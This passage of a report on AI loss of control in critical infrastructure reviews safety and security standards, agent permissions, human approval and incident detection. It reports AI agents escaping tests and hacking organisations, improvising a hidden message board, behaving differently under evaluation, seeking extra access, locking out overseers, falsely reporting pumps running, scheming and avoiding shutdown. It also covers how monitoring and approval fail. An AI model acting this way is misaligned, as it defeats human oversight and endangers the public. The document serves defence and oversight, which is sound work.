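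Voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's entry for the new edition (2026), which still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date. TS 22440 is further behind. Its part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when a vote on it ended in April 2026. For now, operators have a 2010 standard that hardly covers AI, a technical report without requirements, and drafts that may change.

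Standards committees have solved a similar problem before. Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many safety engineers did not want them in safety systems because software was harder to understand than relays, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. Industry then spent years developing methods, published the first IEC 61508 in 1998, and now uses programmable safety systems everywhere. AI may follow the same path, but a safety controller runs a program that people wrote and can read, while nobody writes the rules inside a trained model. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology, concludes that AI developers cannot show compliance with conventional good practice and will need a different kind of safety argument. It recommends caution where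 the consequences are severe and the uncertainty is high.

### Industrial security: zones, connections and response

IEC 62443 is the main family of standards for the security of industrial control systems. An operator who uses it lists its equipment and groups items with similar security needs into zones. Every permitted connection between zones is called a conduit and has its own rules about what may pass. The waterworks might have one zone for the office, one for the control room and the agent, one for the dosing controllers, and one for the safety system, which the standard keeps separate from ordinary control equipment.

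This exercise directly helps against loss of control because the operator has to find out what the agent can connect to, and the agent cannot reprogram a safety system it has no connection to. It also slows down an agent that comes in from outside. ANSI notes that the International Society of Automation, which develops the standards with IEC, believes they can reduce the vulnerabilities of AI in automation.

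The protection weakens when the agent has a legitimate reason to use a conduit. A firewall between the control room and the dosing controllers can block unknown senders and message types, but an instruction to set a high dose on a quiet night would pass because it has the right sender and format. Someone still has to decide which commands are dangerous, since the zones only determine where the agent may send them.

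Zone diagrams can also miss connections, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised. An operator could have a similar hidden link if one vendor remotely updates two copies of a model, one in the control room and one in a safety-related product in another zone. A faulty update would change both copies, even though the zones send nothing to each other.

Operators choose a target security level for each zone, from 1 for casual or accidental breaches to 4 for the most skilled, motivated and well-resourced intruders. This scale rests on a further assumption, that an intruder's skill, motivation and resources rise together. They generally do for humans, because expert teams are expensive, but they need not for an AI agent, as AISI's cheap and successful runs on a simulated corporate network showed. Those runs did not involve industrial controllers, so they do not show that level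 2 is too low for a pumping station. But an operator should no longer justify a low level by arguing that nobody would spend much money attacking a small town.

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) covers the whole organisation and groups the desired results under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An operator describes its current position and its target, then works on the differences. The framework also covers supplier risk, incident communication and restoring systems, and it leaves the choice of methods to the operator.

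The NIST Cybersecurity Framework helps with loss of control mainly by giving staff a working routine for emergencies. A company that can already isolate a computer, preserve its logs and call the right people at night can use the same skills on an AI agent. However, its staff will look for threats to computers and data, and a control incident need not involve any. The security team may therefore see nothing unusual unless someone has told them what the agent must not do. NIST has issued a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies the framework to AI, but it is also a cybersecurity document.

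Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. An operator needs the security standards to keep other people's agents out. For its own agent, it also needs the safety view, to protect the plant from the agent.

### Cyber-informed engineering: removing the worst outcomes

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has developed cyber-informed engineering, which starts from the plant instead of the network. Engineers assume that an intruder will eventually get control of the digital systems, and they change the physical design to prevent the worst results or make them much less damaging.

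The laboratory's most structured version of the method has four steps. The organisation first picks the few events that it could not accept. It then maps everything each event depends on, including suppliers, staff and documents. Next, it works out how a capable intruder would cause the event. Finally, it looks for a change that would block that route, preferably one that involves no software.

In a 2007 test at the laboratory, researchers wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands that opened and closed its breakers out of step with the electricity grid. The breakers worked as designed, but the timing destroyed the machine. A protective relay that stops an out-of-step generator from connecting prevents this damage, whoever sends the commands. The small dosing pump in the waterworks example follows the same principle, as do mechanical stops on valves, relief valves and timers that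 can't be reached over a network.

Of the approaches discussed here, this one needs the least adaptation for AI. Engineers already assume that the commands come from a competent attacker, so it matters little whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent, or whether the agent was acting on instructions. They also don't need to estimate how likely an agent is to misbehave.

One of its principles is that engineers should control who can see detailed information about the plant, such as drawings, settings and test results, because an intruder needs it to plan real damage. This principle deserves more attention from operators who are buying AI. An AI maintenance assistant is useful largely because it has read all of this information. Anyone who takes over the assistant can use its expert knowledge of the plant, and so can the assistant itself if it exceeds its task. The operator could reduce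 this risk by giving the assistant only the documents for the equipment it helps to maintain.

Physical design works best against actions that are too large, too fast or badly timed, but it does not prevent underdosing. It is cheap to include in a new plant and can be expensive to add to an old one. Payment systems have no pipes or breakers, so a bank has to use substitutes, such as delays on large transfers and a transfer limit that a separate computer enforces. Cyber-informed engineering has no counterpart to a safety integrity level (SIL), so an operator cannot use it alone to prove to an insurer or a regulator that it has done enough.

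### AI risk management: responsibilities, records and reviews

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is the usual starting point for managing AI across an organisation. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. In practice, the operator assigns responsibility for AI, records what each system is for and whom it could harm, tests and monitors it, and acts on the results. The operator should also be able to override or switch off a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and have staff who know that this is their job.

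The framework covers every kind of AI, from hiring software to chatbots, in every kind of organisation. It does not specify how quickly someone must be able to switch off a dosing agent, or how to prevent the agent from interfering.

It also leaves the operator to define the conditions under which the AI may work. Khlaaf recommends describing them precisely in an operational design domain, a tool borrowed from self-driving cars. She argues that it is impossible to assess the risks of general-purpose models without one, because they have too many possible uses. An operator has only a few uses in mind, so writing the description is manageable. For the chlorine agent, it might include a flow between 50 and 200 litres a second, a working analyser, a river no cloudier than a set value, and one named version of the model. Outside these conditions, the dosing controller would ignore the agent and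 follow its fixed rule.

With such a description, an operator could catch an agent that meets unfamiliar conditions, but not one that misbehaves under normal conditions. Vendors may try to fill this gap with evidence that their model reliably follows instructions and shares human values. Khlaaf objects that this confuses such alignment with safety. A system that does exactly what its makers intended can still hurt people, so safety requirements must state which harms the system may not cause. An operator that instructs an agent to "keep chlorine in range at the lowest cost" must separately enforce a safety requirement such as "no command from the agent may send unsafe water to the town."

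#### The planned profile for critical infrastructure

NIST has begun work on a profile that adapts its framework for infrastructure operators. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced the work on 7 April and invited operators to contribute. The finished profile should help operators choose suitable practices and give vendors requirements they can act on. Sheh and Stanley list several needs that matter in a plant, including predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and gradual rather than sudden loss of performance. They also want to reconcile the vocabularies of AI, OT and security specialists. No draft of the profile appears to have followed by early December.

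The note is two pages long, so it is too early to judge the resulting profile. The needs it lists do not include loss of control, but one of its examples shows why they should. In that example, an AI agent responds to cyberattacks by itself, within guardrails that staff have tested. To be useful, such an agent needs authority to cut connections and disable accounts. If it exceeded its task, it could use that authority to lock out the people trying to stop it. The profile would help operators more if it covered how to keep an emergency access route that the agent cannot close.

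#### A certificate, and two government guides

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI, and organisations can be certified as meeting it. To meet it, an operator sets policies, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. ANSI describes it alongside ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk but doesn't offer certification. When an operator is choosing a vendor, a certificate is useful evidence that the vendor has a working system for managing AI, but it doesn't show that a particular AI agent is safe to connect to equipment such as a pump.

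The US Department of Homeland Security published guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators in 2024. The guidelines distinguish attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI. An agent that acts without instruction has to go in the third category, along with ordinary errors. *Operationalizing the Gen-AI Voluntary Code of Conduct for Canadian Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024), from CFDIR, a forum of government and industry, borrows heavily from the US guidelines.

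The Canadian guide is short and easy to read. It recommends that operators track every AI system they use, including those staff have installed without permission. They should agree on responsibilities with each vendor, prepare procedures for AI failures as well as attacks, test systems actively, and pay special attention to risks they find hard to measure. They should generally consider human supervision for any AI that makes decisions.

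The guide works well as a checklist for a first meeting, but it gives less help to an engineer who has to decide what the supervisor must be able to see or how fast to intervene. CFDIR deliberately kept it broad, and organisations may follow whichever of its suggestions they like. Some, such as watermarking AI-generated content, have little to do with running a plant. The acknowledgements list BlackBerry, IBM, Thales Canada and two government bodies, but no power company, waterworks or hospital, which may explain why the advice stays general.

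More specific guidance is available from CISA and its partners on AI in operational technology, and from several governments on AI agents. It mainly concerns later decisions about what an operator should allow an AI system to do.

### Why operators find the guidance hard to use

The paper from the CSET workshop, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), reports that organisations were often unsure how to apply NIST's AI framework alongside its cybersecurity framework. Both involve governance, inventories, monitoring and response, so a company that follows them separately may end up with two lists of systems and two teams that each expect the other to deal with the agent.

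The participants in the June 2024 workshop came from government, research, industry and five infrastructure sectors, which did not include health. Microsoft paid for the workshop and the report. The report records what participants said, not how common each problem is. The researchers found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology at the time. The participants were therefore struggling with guidance for fairly simple systems, and agents that can act on equipment will not make this easier.

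A lack of money and staff was a larger obstacle than the wording of the guidance. The workshop found that resources differed greatly between and within sectors, and recommended shorter, prioritised guidance for organisations with less to spend. ANSI adds that control engineers may know little about testing AI, while AI specialists may not know the industrial safety standards. A large power company can hire both, but a small waterworks may have one engineer responsible for the pumps, the computers and the AI.

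Reporting was also weak. Companies have established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks, but Crichton and colleagues found no equivalent for AI and no clear definition of an AI incident. The American practices of October 2026 have since defined the term, but only for incidents involving agents.

A small operator should therefore not try to adopt every framework in full. Judging from the strengths described above, it could sensibly start by adding the agent to the plant's existing hazard analysis as a possible cause. Its engineers can then apply the questions from cyber-informed engineering to the two or three worst outcomes, and check that no connection leads from the agent to the safety system. After that, the operator can use NIST's AI framework as a list of responsibilities and make one named person answerable for all of them. It can leave the certificate until later, unless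 a customer or regulator demands it.

The table compares the frameworks on six needs. Its entries are judgements inferred from the frameworks' texts. The last column shows what an operator would still have to add if it used every framework.

| Need | Functional safety: IEC 61508, IEC 61511, TR 5469 | Security: IEC 62443, Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Cyber-informed engineering | AI management: NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001, US and Canadian guides | Still missing |
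|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario identification | Hazards of the process | Attacks on computers and networks | The worst physical outcomes | Failure and misuse of each AI system | An agent that looks for ways around safeguards |
| Limits on AI authority | A safe range for commands, in TR 5469 only | Which equipment and accounts the agent can use | What the equipment can physically do | Human supervision, in general terms | Rules for which commands an agent may send, and when |
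| Independent protection | Strong, with a required reliability | Separate zones for safety equipment | Strong, and without software where possible | Very little | Checks that the agent cannot reach the protection through staff or suppliers |
| Detection | Dangerous conditions in the plant | Intrusions and unusual traffic | Some, through planned defences | Falling performance | Valid commands that nobody instructed |
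| Fallback operation | A safe state, often a shutdown | Restoring computers and data | Manual or simpler operation, planned in the design | A way to switch the AI off | Running the service for weeks without the AI |
| Reporting | Equipment failures, mainly within the company | Cyber incidents | Very little | AI incidents, in general terms | Shared thresholds and channels for all AI incidents |

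## What should an AI system in a plant be allowed to do?

Existing frameworks give operators few rules about which commands an AI system may send to equipment, so operators have to set their own before connecting the system. They also have to review these rules at every model update, because the new version may behave differently even with the same job, account and connections.

An operator should first ask whether the job needs AI at all. CISA advises checking whether an established technology would do it, and NSA (2025), in its release on the same guidance, advised adding AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance includes a fictional assessment that shows how easily a company can weigh benefits and risks with too little care. The company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and hopes to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent.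 Under "risk" it lists only that staff might replace equipment too early. It leaves out the more dangerous error, in which the model misses a failure that staff no longer look for themselves.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues found that researchers disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control and how strong those abilities would have to be. Their framework therefore bases the limits on three things that an organisation can decide without settling that dispute, rather than on what a model can do.

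A deployment context consists of a setting and a job. An army might use one AI system to transcribe archive documents and another to select targets, but only the second context is high-stakes. In a high-stakes context, a malfunction would probably cause severe harm and would be likely to spread because of complexity and lack of time. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure among the high-stakes settings, but the job still matters. A model that forecasts how much chlorine a waterworks will buy is much less dangerous than one that sets the chlorine dose.

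An affordance is something in an AI system's environment that lets it affect the world, such as a network connection or a write channel to a controller. A permission is authorisation to use an affordance. For example, an agent may be connected to a pump controller but only have permission to read from it. Removing the connection is usually safer than removing the permission, because a permission is often a software setting that someone can change in a minute.

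Adapted for an operator, the framework's main questions are:

- Is the context high-stakes, or would the requested access make it so?
- What could fail, and could the failure spread to other systems?
- Does the job need this access?
- What else could the system do with it, and would a narrower permission prevent that?
- How much less would people see or approve?
- Could the system persuade someone to give it more access?
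- Do the remaining risks outweigh the benefits?

Stix and colleagues apply the questions to an imaginary agent that manages a person's email. They remove its internet access, which it doesn't need, and its permission to delete messages, because archiving them is enough. The agent can attach files from only one folder, and it can see from the calendar when the user is busy but not why. The best argument for the method is that these restrictions inconvenience the user very little.

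The example deliberately leaves out attackers, such as someone who hides instructions in an email. An operator has to account for them by treating everything an agent reads as a way for outsiders to use the agent's permissions. Stix and colleagues have not tested the framework on a real deployment, and they expect it to weaken over time as commercial pressure loosens restrictions and more capable systems find ways around them.

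### A maintenance agent asks for access to the pumps

Suppose a water company has an agent that reads vibration data from its pumping stations, orders parts and books repair crews. Each station has a main pump and a standby. After a successful year, the agent suggests in its weekly report that it could prevent more breakdowns if it had write access to the pump controllers, because it could then switch to the standby as soon as it predicted a fault. The maintenance manager likes the idea and passes it on.

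Stix and colleagues advise deciding in advance whether an AI system may ask for more access at all, because people may grant it without considering the consequences. Here, the manager should at least have to make the case for more access without using text the agent wrote.

The agent doesn't need to switch the pumps itself, because the control room can do it. If the agent made 30 switches a year and each saved 20 minutes, the company would save ten hours of staff time a year, but it would also open a channel that might let the agent stop pumps or change alarm limits.

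The new access would also make an old permission more dangerous. The agent already decides when crews take standby pumps apart. If it could also stop the main pump, it could leave a station with no working pump. The company therefore has to review all the agent's access together, with a result such as this:

| Access | Does the job need it? | Worst likely use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read vibration data | Yes | Reveals which pumps are weak | Allow, from a copy outside the control network |
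| Order parts | Yes | Wastes money or orders the wrong part | Allow up to a spending limit |
| Book crews | Yes | Takes both pumps out of service | Allow, but the booking system rejects overlapping work |
| Ask the control room to switch pumps | No, but it is useful | Persuades staff to make a bad switch | Allow a few requests per shift |
| Write to pump controllers | No | Stops the water or silences an alarm | Refuse |

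The company might have a better reason at an unstaffed station, where a failing bearing could wreck the pump within minutes. Even there, a simple vibration switch could start the standby and then stop the main pump without any AI.

Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the review at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one. The new model might find a way around the booking system that the old one did not, so the company cannot assume that last year's decisions still hold.

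### What the government guidance recommends

Two sets of voluntary guidance cover these decisions. CISA and its partners published the first, on AI in OT, in December 2025. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the second, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with CISA, NSA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British centres. It deals mainly with agents built on language models, and more with IT than with plant equipment.

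The agent guidance is the stricter of the two. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. CISA's OT guidance does not rule out AI that acts on equipment, but advises operators to limit active control without a person involved. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". An operator who follows both could let a predictive model adjust a set point under supervision, but could not give the maintenance agent write access to the pumps.

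| Topic | CISA on AI in OT | ASD's ACSC on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Involve staff in critical decisions, and add points where they can step in if AI changes control logic | The designer or operator, never the agent, decides which actions need approval, and high-impact actions always do |
| Data flow | Send data out of the OT network without giving the AI a standing connection into it | Isolate agents and check what enters and leaves the system |
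| Agent identity | Record the AI under an identity distinct from ordinary users and machines | Give each agent its own cryptographic keys and keep a register of agents |
| Testing | Use test equipment first, then realistic systems, then the live plant | Test in isolation, simulate attacks and increase autonomy gradually |
| Failsafes | Return to conventional automation or manual control | Stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and keep a known good version to return to |

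The advice on data flow makes the biggest difference to the maintenance agent. A computer in the control network can copy the vibration readings to an office server every few minutes over a one-way link. An intruder who takes over the agent then has no connection back to the pumps. Giving the agent write access would require a path in the other direction, which would remove this protection.

A separate identity for the agent helps both investigators and staff. If the agent used the maintenance manager's account, the log would attribute its actions to the manager, and staff could not cut off the agent without locking out the manager too. ASD's ACSC also recommends checking an agent's authority at every request. In one of its fictional examples, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access and reviews that access only once, when the agent starts work. An attacker later breaks into a minor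 tool that the agent uses and approves payments using the agent's rights, but the logs look normal.

For a model update, the operator could combine the testing advice from both documents by running the new version on recorded data, then on spare equipment, and then on live data with its commands recorded but not sent. It would then restore the agent's permissions one at a time. But ASD's ACSC warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so good test results are a reason to go ahead with the update, but not to remove limits.

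The two documents also differ on failsafes. An office agent can usually stop and wait for a person, but a plant agent that stops halfway through changing over two pumps may leave both of them off. The plant therefore needs CISA's version of a failsafe, with a conventional controller that completes or reverses the change.

### Fixed limits or case-by-case judgement?

An operator could avoid some of this work by ruling out certain uses. In *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, a group of control system suppliers proposed a "bright line" under which generative AI may not control high-consequence systems on its own. It may suggest an action, but a person, called the "command broker", must make the final decision.

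Their reason is that a generative model can give different answers to the same input and is far too complex for engineers to check every path through it. Engineers met a milder form of this problem in the 1990s, when the software for new digital controls in nuclear plants was too large to prove correct. For some extremely critical systems, they added a simple logic device that they could test completely and that kept the digital system within set limits.

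The suppliers sort uses of AI by what each sector's regulators protect. Electricity regulators protect the reliability of the grid, so the suppliers would restrict AI that affects the balance of supply and demand or regional grid coordination. They would assess other uses in generation, transmission and distribution case by case. In nuclear power, they would restrict AI that supports or controls safety-related applications. By the same logic, a waterworks would restrict AI that controls disinfection and assess AI that schedules pumps case by case.

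A limit based on what an AI system could damage would be safer than one based on the type of AI. The suppliers distinguish generative AI from other machine learning, which they regard as more predictable and easier to check. However, experts in functional safety consider most deep learning hard to verify, whether or not it is generative. Even a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is predictable only after someone has found the error.

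The suppliers also have a commercial interest. Most already sell AI products, and the briefing says unclear regulation discourages investment. But the line would also stop them selling their most ambitious products, so their interest is not a strong reason to dismiss the line. Its lack of official status is a bigger practical problem. ISA's own position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, lists many of the same dangers and calls for standards and training, but sets no limit.

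The case for judging each use separately is that the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. A general ban could also block systems that improve safety, such as one that isolates a burst main faster than a lone worker can. Stix and colleagues mostly favour deciding case by case, and would reject outright only extreme uses such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

But individual judgement requires someone with the time and authority to say no. Cybersecurity Dive reported that many infrastructure providers, especially in the water sector, have tiny security budgets and no dedicated security staff. These providers may have nobody to object when executives rush to adopt AI. Even a well-staffed operator can gradually allow an AI system to do too much, because each new permission looks small compared with those it has already granted.

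A reasonable compromise, inferred from these arguments, is a short list of fixed bans, with everything else judged case by case. An agent should never be able to write to the safety system, change alarm limits, extend its own permissions or edit its logs. ASD's ACSC already recommends the last two bans. All four interfere little with ordinary work, because few jobs need such access. A senior manager outside the project should have to approve any exception in writing.

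### When does human approval work?

The bright line and the government guidance both rely on a person to approve what the AI proposes. Human approval works best when decisions are rare and slow, and the person has information that did not come from the AI. CISA recommends training staff to check AI results against other sensors or their own senses. For example, an engineer who sees only the agent's summary can judge little except whether it sounds plausible, but one who can also listen to the pump may catch a false prediction.

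Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. Psychologists have studied it for decades, but neither set of guidance cites any experiments. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may overlook safety information that the AI missed, and that false alarms add to their mental load. ASD's ACSC warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. These warnings are plausible, but they don't include an estimate of how often tired staff would approve a dangerous request.

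The workload alone can make human approval meaningless. Suppose an agent sends 120 requests during each 12-hour night shift, and checking each one properly takes five minutes. The checks would take ten hours, so the person on shift would soon start approving requests without reading them.

Suppose also that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the person misses one in ten of those, the same rate as for the waterworks alarm. The agent would send about 44 dangerous requests a year, and the person would miss four or five of them. The real number would probably be higher, because an alarm signals that something is wrong, whereas a dangerous request looks like all the others.

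#### Fewer requests, more people or firmer limits

With a limit of six requests a night, the checks would take half an hour. If the share of dangerous requests stayed the same, about two would arrive each year, and one would get through roughly every five years. ASD's ACSC recommends rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious activity, and a limit on approval requests extends that idea. A misbehaving agent could still use all six requests for harmful actions. A storm may also require far more than six decisions, and staff should then take over with conventional automation instead of raising the limit.

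A second approver could reduce the misses from one in ten to one in a hundred, but only if the two people make their mistakes independently. They may not, since each may assume the other has checked. Giving them different information helps. For example, one could see the agent's request and the other only the plant's readings. ASD's ACSC proposes a variant in which several agents must agree on moderate-stakes actions, and a person must also approve high-stakes ones. But if the agents run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake. At a plant with one person on shift, the second approver would have to be reached at home by phone, which is too slow for urgent decisions.

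CISA notes that when AI acts directly on equipment, a problem can escalate before staff know about it. Human approval cannot protect against that, so the controller itself has to enforce hard bounds on set points. But a command within those bounds can still be dangerous, for example when a crew is working inside a pipe, and a person who knows about the crew can reject it. Operators should therefore use bounds against fast or extreme actions and reserve approval for unusual actions that are slow or hard to reverse. If nobody answers an approval request, it should expire without any action.

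An operator can measure how well approval works by occasionally inserting a bad request that the controller would reject anyway. Staff should know that these tests happen and that nobody will punish them for a mistake. The operator needs many tests before it can trust the result. Even if staff caught all of the first 20 test requests, they could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of bad requests, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

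### What should the supplier's contract say?

An operator can apply these limits only if it knows what its suppliers have installed. Some control devices now come with AI built in, and CISA warns that this AI may need an internet connection. CISA advises operators to negotiate for details of every AI feature, a list of the product's software components, and the location where the models run. The contract should also limit how the vendor may use the operator's data.

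An operator's contract should require the vendor to give advance notice of model changes and allow the operator to refuse them. We infer both terms from the need to review an agent's permissions at each update; CISA's contract advice does not include them. The notice should cover new instructions, tools and training as well as a new model, since any of these can change what an agent does. Thirty days' notice, with early access to a test version, would give a small team time to repeat its checks. ASD's ACSC recommends using only approved versions of an agent's tools and keeping the ability to return to a known good state, but an operator can do neither if the vendor changes the product without telling it.

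An operator that refuses an update may leave a security flaw unfixed, so the contract should require the vendor to supply security fixes separately from model changes wherever possible. A vendor that rents its model from a developer may be unable to keep an old version once the developer withdraws it, but it can still promise that the rest of the product will work with the AI switched off.

The operator should receive its own copy of the logs, in a form its staff can read. The logs should show what the agent read, which model version was running, what commands it sent and who approved them. Without these records, the operator may never learn whether an agent closed a valve because of a faulty meter, an attacker or its own choice. ASD's ACSC points out that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, so the two sides should agree in advance what to keep and for how long.

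CISA wants vendors to tell customers about any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This low threshold is useful because the vendor would have to report before anyone is harmed. An operator could strengthen the requirement by including incidents at other customers and setting a deadline, such as 24 hours. The notice should go to someone who can disconnect the product at night rather than to the purchasing department.

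The contract needs a separate clause for AI features that the vendor adds in routine updates without being asked. CISA recommends that the operator control when AI features are on or off. The clause can go further and require the vendor to deliver every new feature switched off and with no new outside connections. Staff should still install each update on a spare device first and watch its network traffic, because CISA warns that vendors may not be open about functions that make external connections.

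A small water company may be unable to change a large vendor's standard terms, but it can still decide what to connect. If the company cannot switch off the AI in a device, that device should have no way to send commands to other equipment.

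## How would an operator notice that control is being lost, and contain it?

Even a carefully restricted agent may do something its operator did not foresee, and the operator's restrictions don't apply to an agent that breaks in from outside. In both cases, staff have to notice the problem and stop it before the plant harms anyone.

The most detailed official advice is the set of ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) traces them to a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. The agencies wrote mainly for companies that train and test agents, especially those working with unreleased models or reduced safeguards (Hale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*),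 but NSA strongly encourages every organisation that uses the technology to adopt the practices.

### Which of the ten practices fit a plant?

The table goes through the practices in the agencies' five stages. The last two columns are inferred.

| Stage | Practice | Does it fit an operator? | What an operator would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Mostly unchanged | Limit access and connections, and build a fast way to cut off the agent |
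| Prepare | 2. Organisation and staff | Mostly unchanged | Run drills, and score severity by the effect on the service |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Needs adapting | Watch the plant as well as the computers |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Unchanged | Keep the agent away from alarms and logs, and test both |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Needs adapting | Get the vendor's logs as well as its own |
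| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down | Needs adapting | Stop the agent but keep the service running |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before resuming | Needs adapting | Restore the service first and the agent much later |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Needs adapting | Call customers who depend on the service, neighbouring utilities and the vendor |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Needs adapting | Use the channels that already exist for outages and cyberattacks |
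| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Needs adapting | Publish the lessons without the plant's technical details |

All of the practices are relevant, but some of the advice in the first one does not apply to every operator. NIST recommends restricting any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An operator that rents a model over the internet does not hold the weights, so this advice matters only to operators that run an open-weight model on their own machines.

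NIST also recommends single-use infrastructure, meaning computers that staff wipe or discard after each task so that an agent can't leave anything behind. A water company can do that with the server that runs the agent, but its pump controllers may stay in service for 20 years. The company can instead compare each controller's program with a stored copy every week.

NIST advises having both people and AI systems test the safeguards by attacking them before anyone relies on them. It would use AI for this only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. In a plant, that means using AI testers only on spare equipment with no connection to the live network.

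The second practice includes a channel for reports from outsiders. An operator needs a phone number that someone with authority to act will answer, even at night, so that a developer that finds the operator's passwords in its own agents' files can report them. NIST also recommends severity scores but leaves a common scoring method to future work, so for now each operator has to write its own.

Johnson reports that the agencies warn against relying solely on AI to monitor other AI. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that developers do almost exactly that because their tests produce too much data for people to read. Monitoring is easier for most operators. For example, an agent that schedules maintenance might send a few dozen commands a day, and a short program with fixed rules can check every one.

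Developers and operators differ most in the response stage. A developer can usually end a test at any moment and lose only time, whereas an operator has to stop the agent while keeping the water running. The agencies also want executives to personally take part in deciding whether to pause or restart a project. An operator should split these decisions, so that the person on shift can stop the agent immediately but only a senior manager can approve restarting it.

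The agencies have not settled who does what when an incident involves several companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects that still need work.

### Checking the agent against the plant

An agent's own reports are weak evidence, because a faulty or misbehaving agent may report that all is well. Staff should compare them with physical measurements that reach the control room without passing through the agent.

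Suppose a reservoir is 5 metres deep and holds 20,000 cubic metres, so each metre of depth holds 4,000. The town uses 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and pumps normally replace them. One night an agent stops the pumps but goes on reporting that they are running. For any tank,

change in stored water = water in − water out.

The level falls by 1,000 ÷ 4,000 = 0.25 metres an hour, whereas it would stay constant if the pumps were running. If a simple program compares the agent's report with an independent level sensor, and is set to sound an alarm when they differ by 4 centimetres, the alarm will sound after about ten minutes. An ordinary low-level alarm set half a metre below the starting level would take two hours.

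The same idea works elsewhere. The current a motor draws shows whether it is turning, and a meter plugged into any socket shows the grid's frequency. But these comparisons reveal only what has already changed in the plant, so they would not reveal an agent that is quietly collecting passwords.

### Commands, traffic and near misses

To catch such an agent earlier, staff have to watch what it sends. As the trade publication TechInformed explains, a command that someone has tricked the agent into sending still runs under the agent's identity, so logs alone may not reveal misuse.

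An operator could run two checks that don't need AI. It could match every command to a work order or standing task that a person has approved, and flag any command without a match. It could also flag commands that are normal in themselves but badly timed, such as stopping a pump while its standby pump is disassembled.

Refused commands deserve the closest attention because they show that the agent tried to exceed its limits. If the network refuses every agent that isn't on the operator's register, a refused agent is also a warning, because an unknown agent may already be inside.

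CISA's November alert lists signs of an attack by AI agents, and these signs would be just as useful for detecting an agent that nobody is directing. They include bursts of activity, disabled security tools, and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the machine sending it. Plant equipment mostly communicates with the same few machines, so a new destination stands out. An agent with a permitted connection to its vendor could still send data through it, so the operator should also record how much data the agent sends and when.

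Many operators lack the basic equipment to notice or contain a loss of control. NSA (2026) listed weak monitoring and insufficiently divided networks among persistent problems. *NSA Releases Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene to Counter AI-Enhanced Targeting*, from WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for water utilities, highlights networks with no boundary between office IT and OT. On such a network, staff may never see an agent move from the billing system to the pumps. WaterISAC suggests that small utilities start with the NSA guide's first tier of steps, which are simple and have a large effect.

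Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so operators should prefer signs that don't depend on a model's own account of its reasoning.

Near-miss records help staff notice gradual changes in an agent's behavior. Each record should include what the agent tried, what stopped it, who noticed, and which version of the model was running. Suppose a controller normally refuses two of the agent's commands a month, but refuses seven in the month after a model update. If refusals were independent events at the old rate, seven or more would occur in only about one month in 220, so the update has probably changed how the agent behaves. Staff should count separate episodes, because seven retries of one command are only one near miss.

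### Borrowing a method from intelligence agencies

An operator has few incidents in its own records, so it also needs to follow incidents elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts "indications and warning", a method that intelligence agencies use to track approaching threats. Analysts first decide which behaviours would signal danger, and call these indicators. An indication is documented evidence that one of these behaviours has occurred.

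The institute proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, in which a system pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of people, and coordination with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- actions to avoid shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources or access without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- drift in the behaviour of a model over time.

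The institute found evidence of all seven in experiments, academic research and deployed products, but a shift supervisor could recognise only some of them. Refused logins show an attempt to gain access, and near-miss records may show drift. A waterworks has no means of testing whether a system is scheming, because that depends on the system's hidden aims.

The institute's warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures don't work. At level 1 the evidence comes only from research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm.

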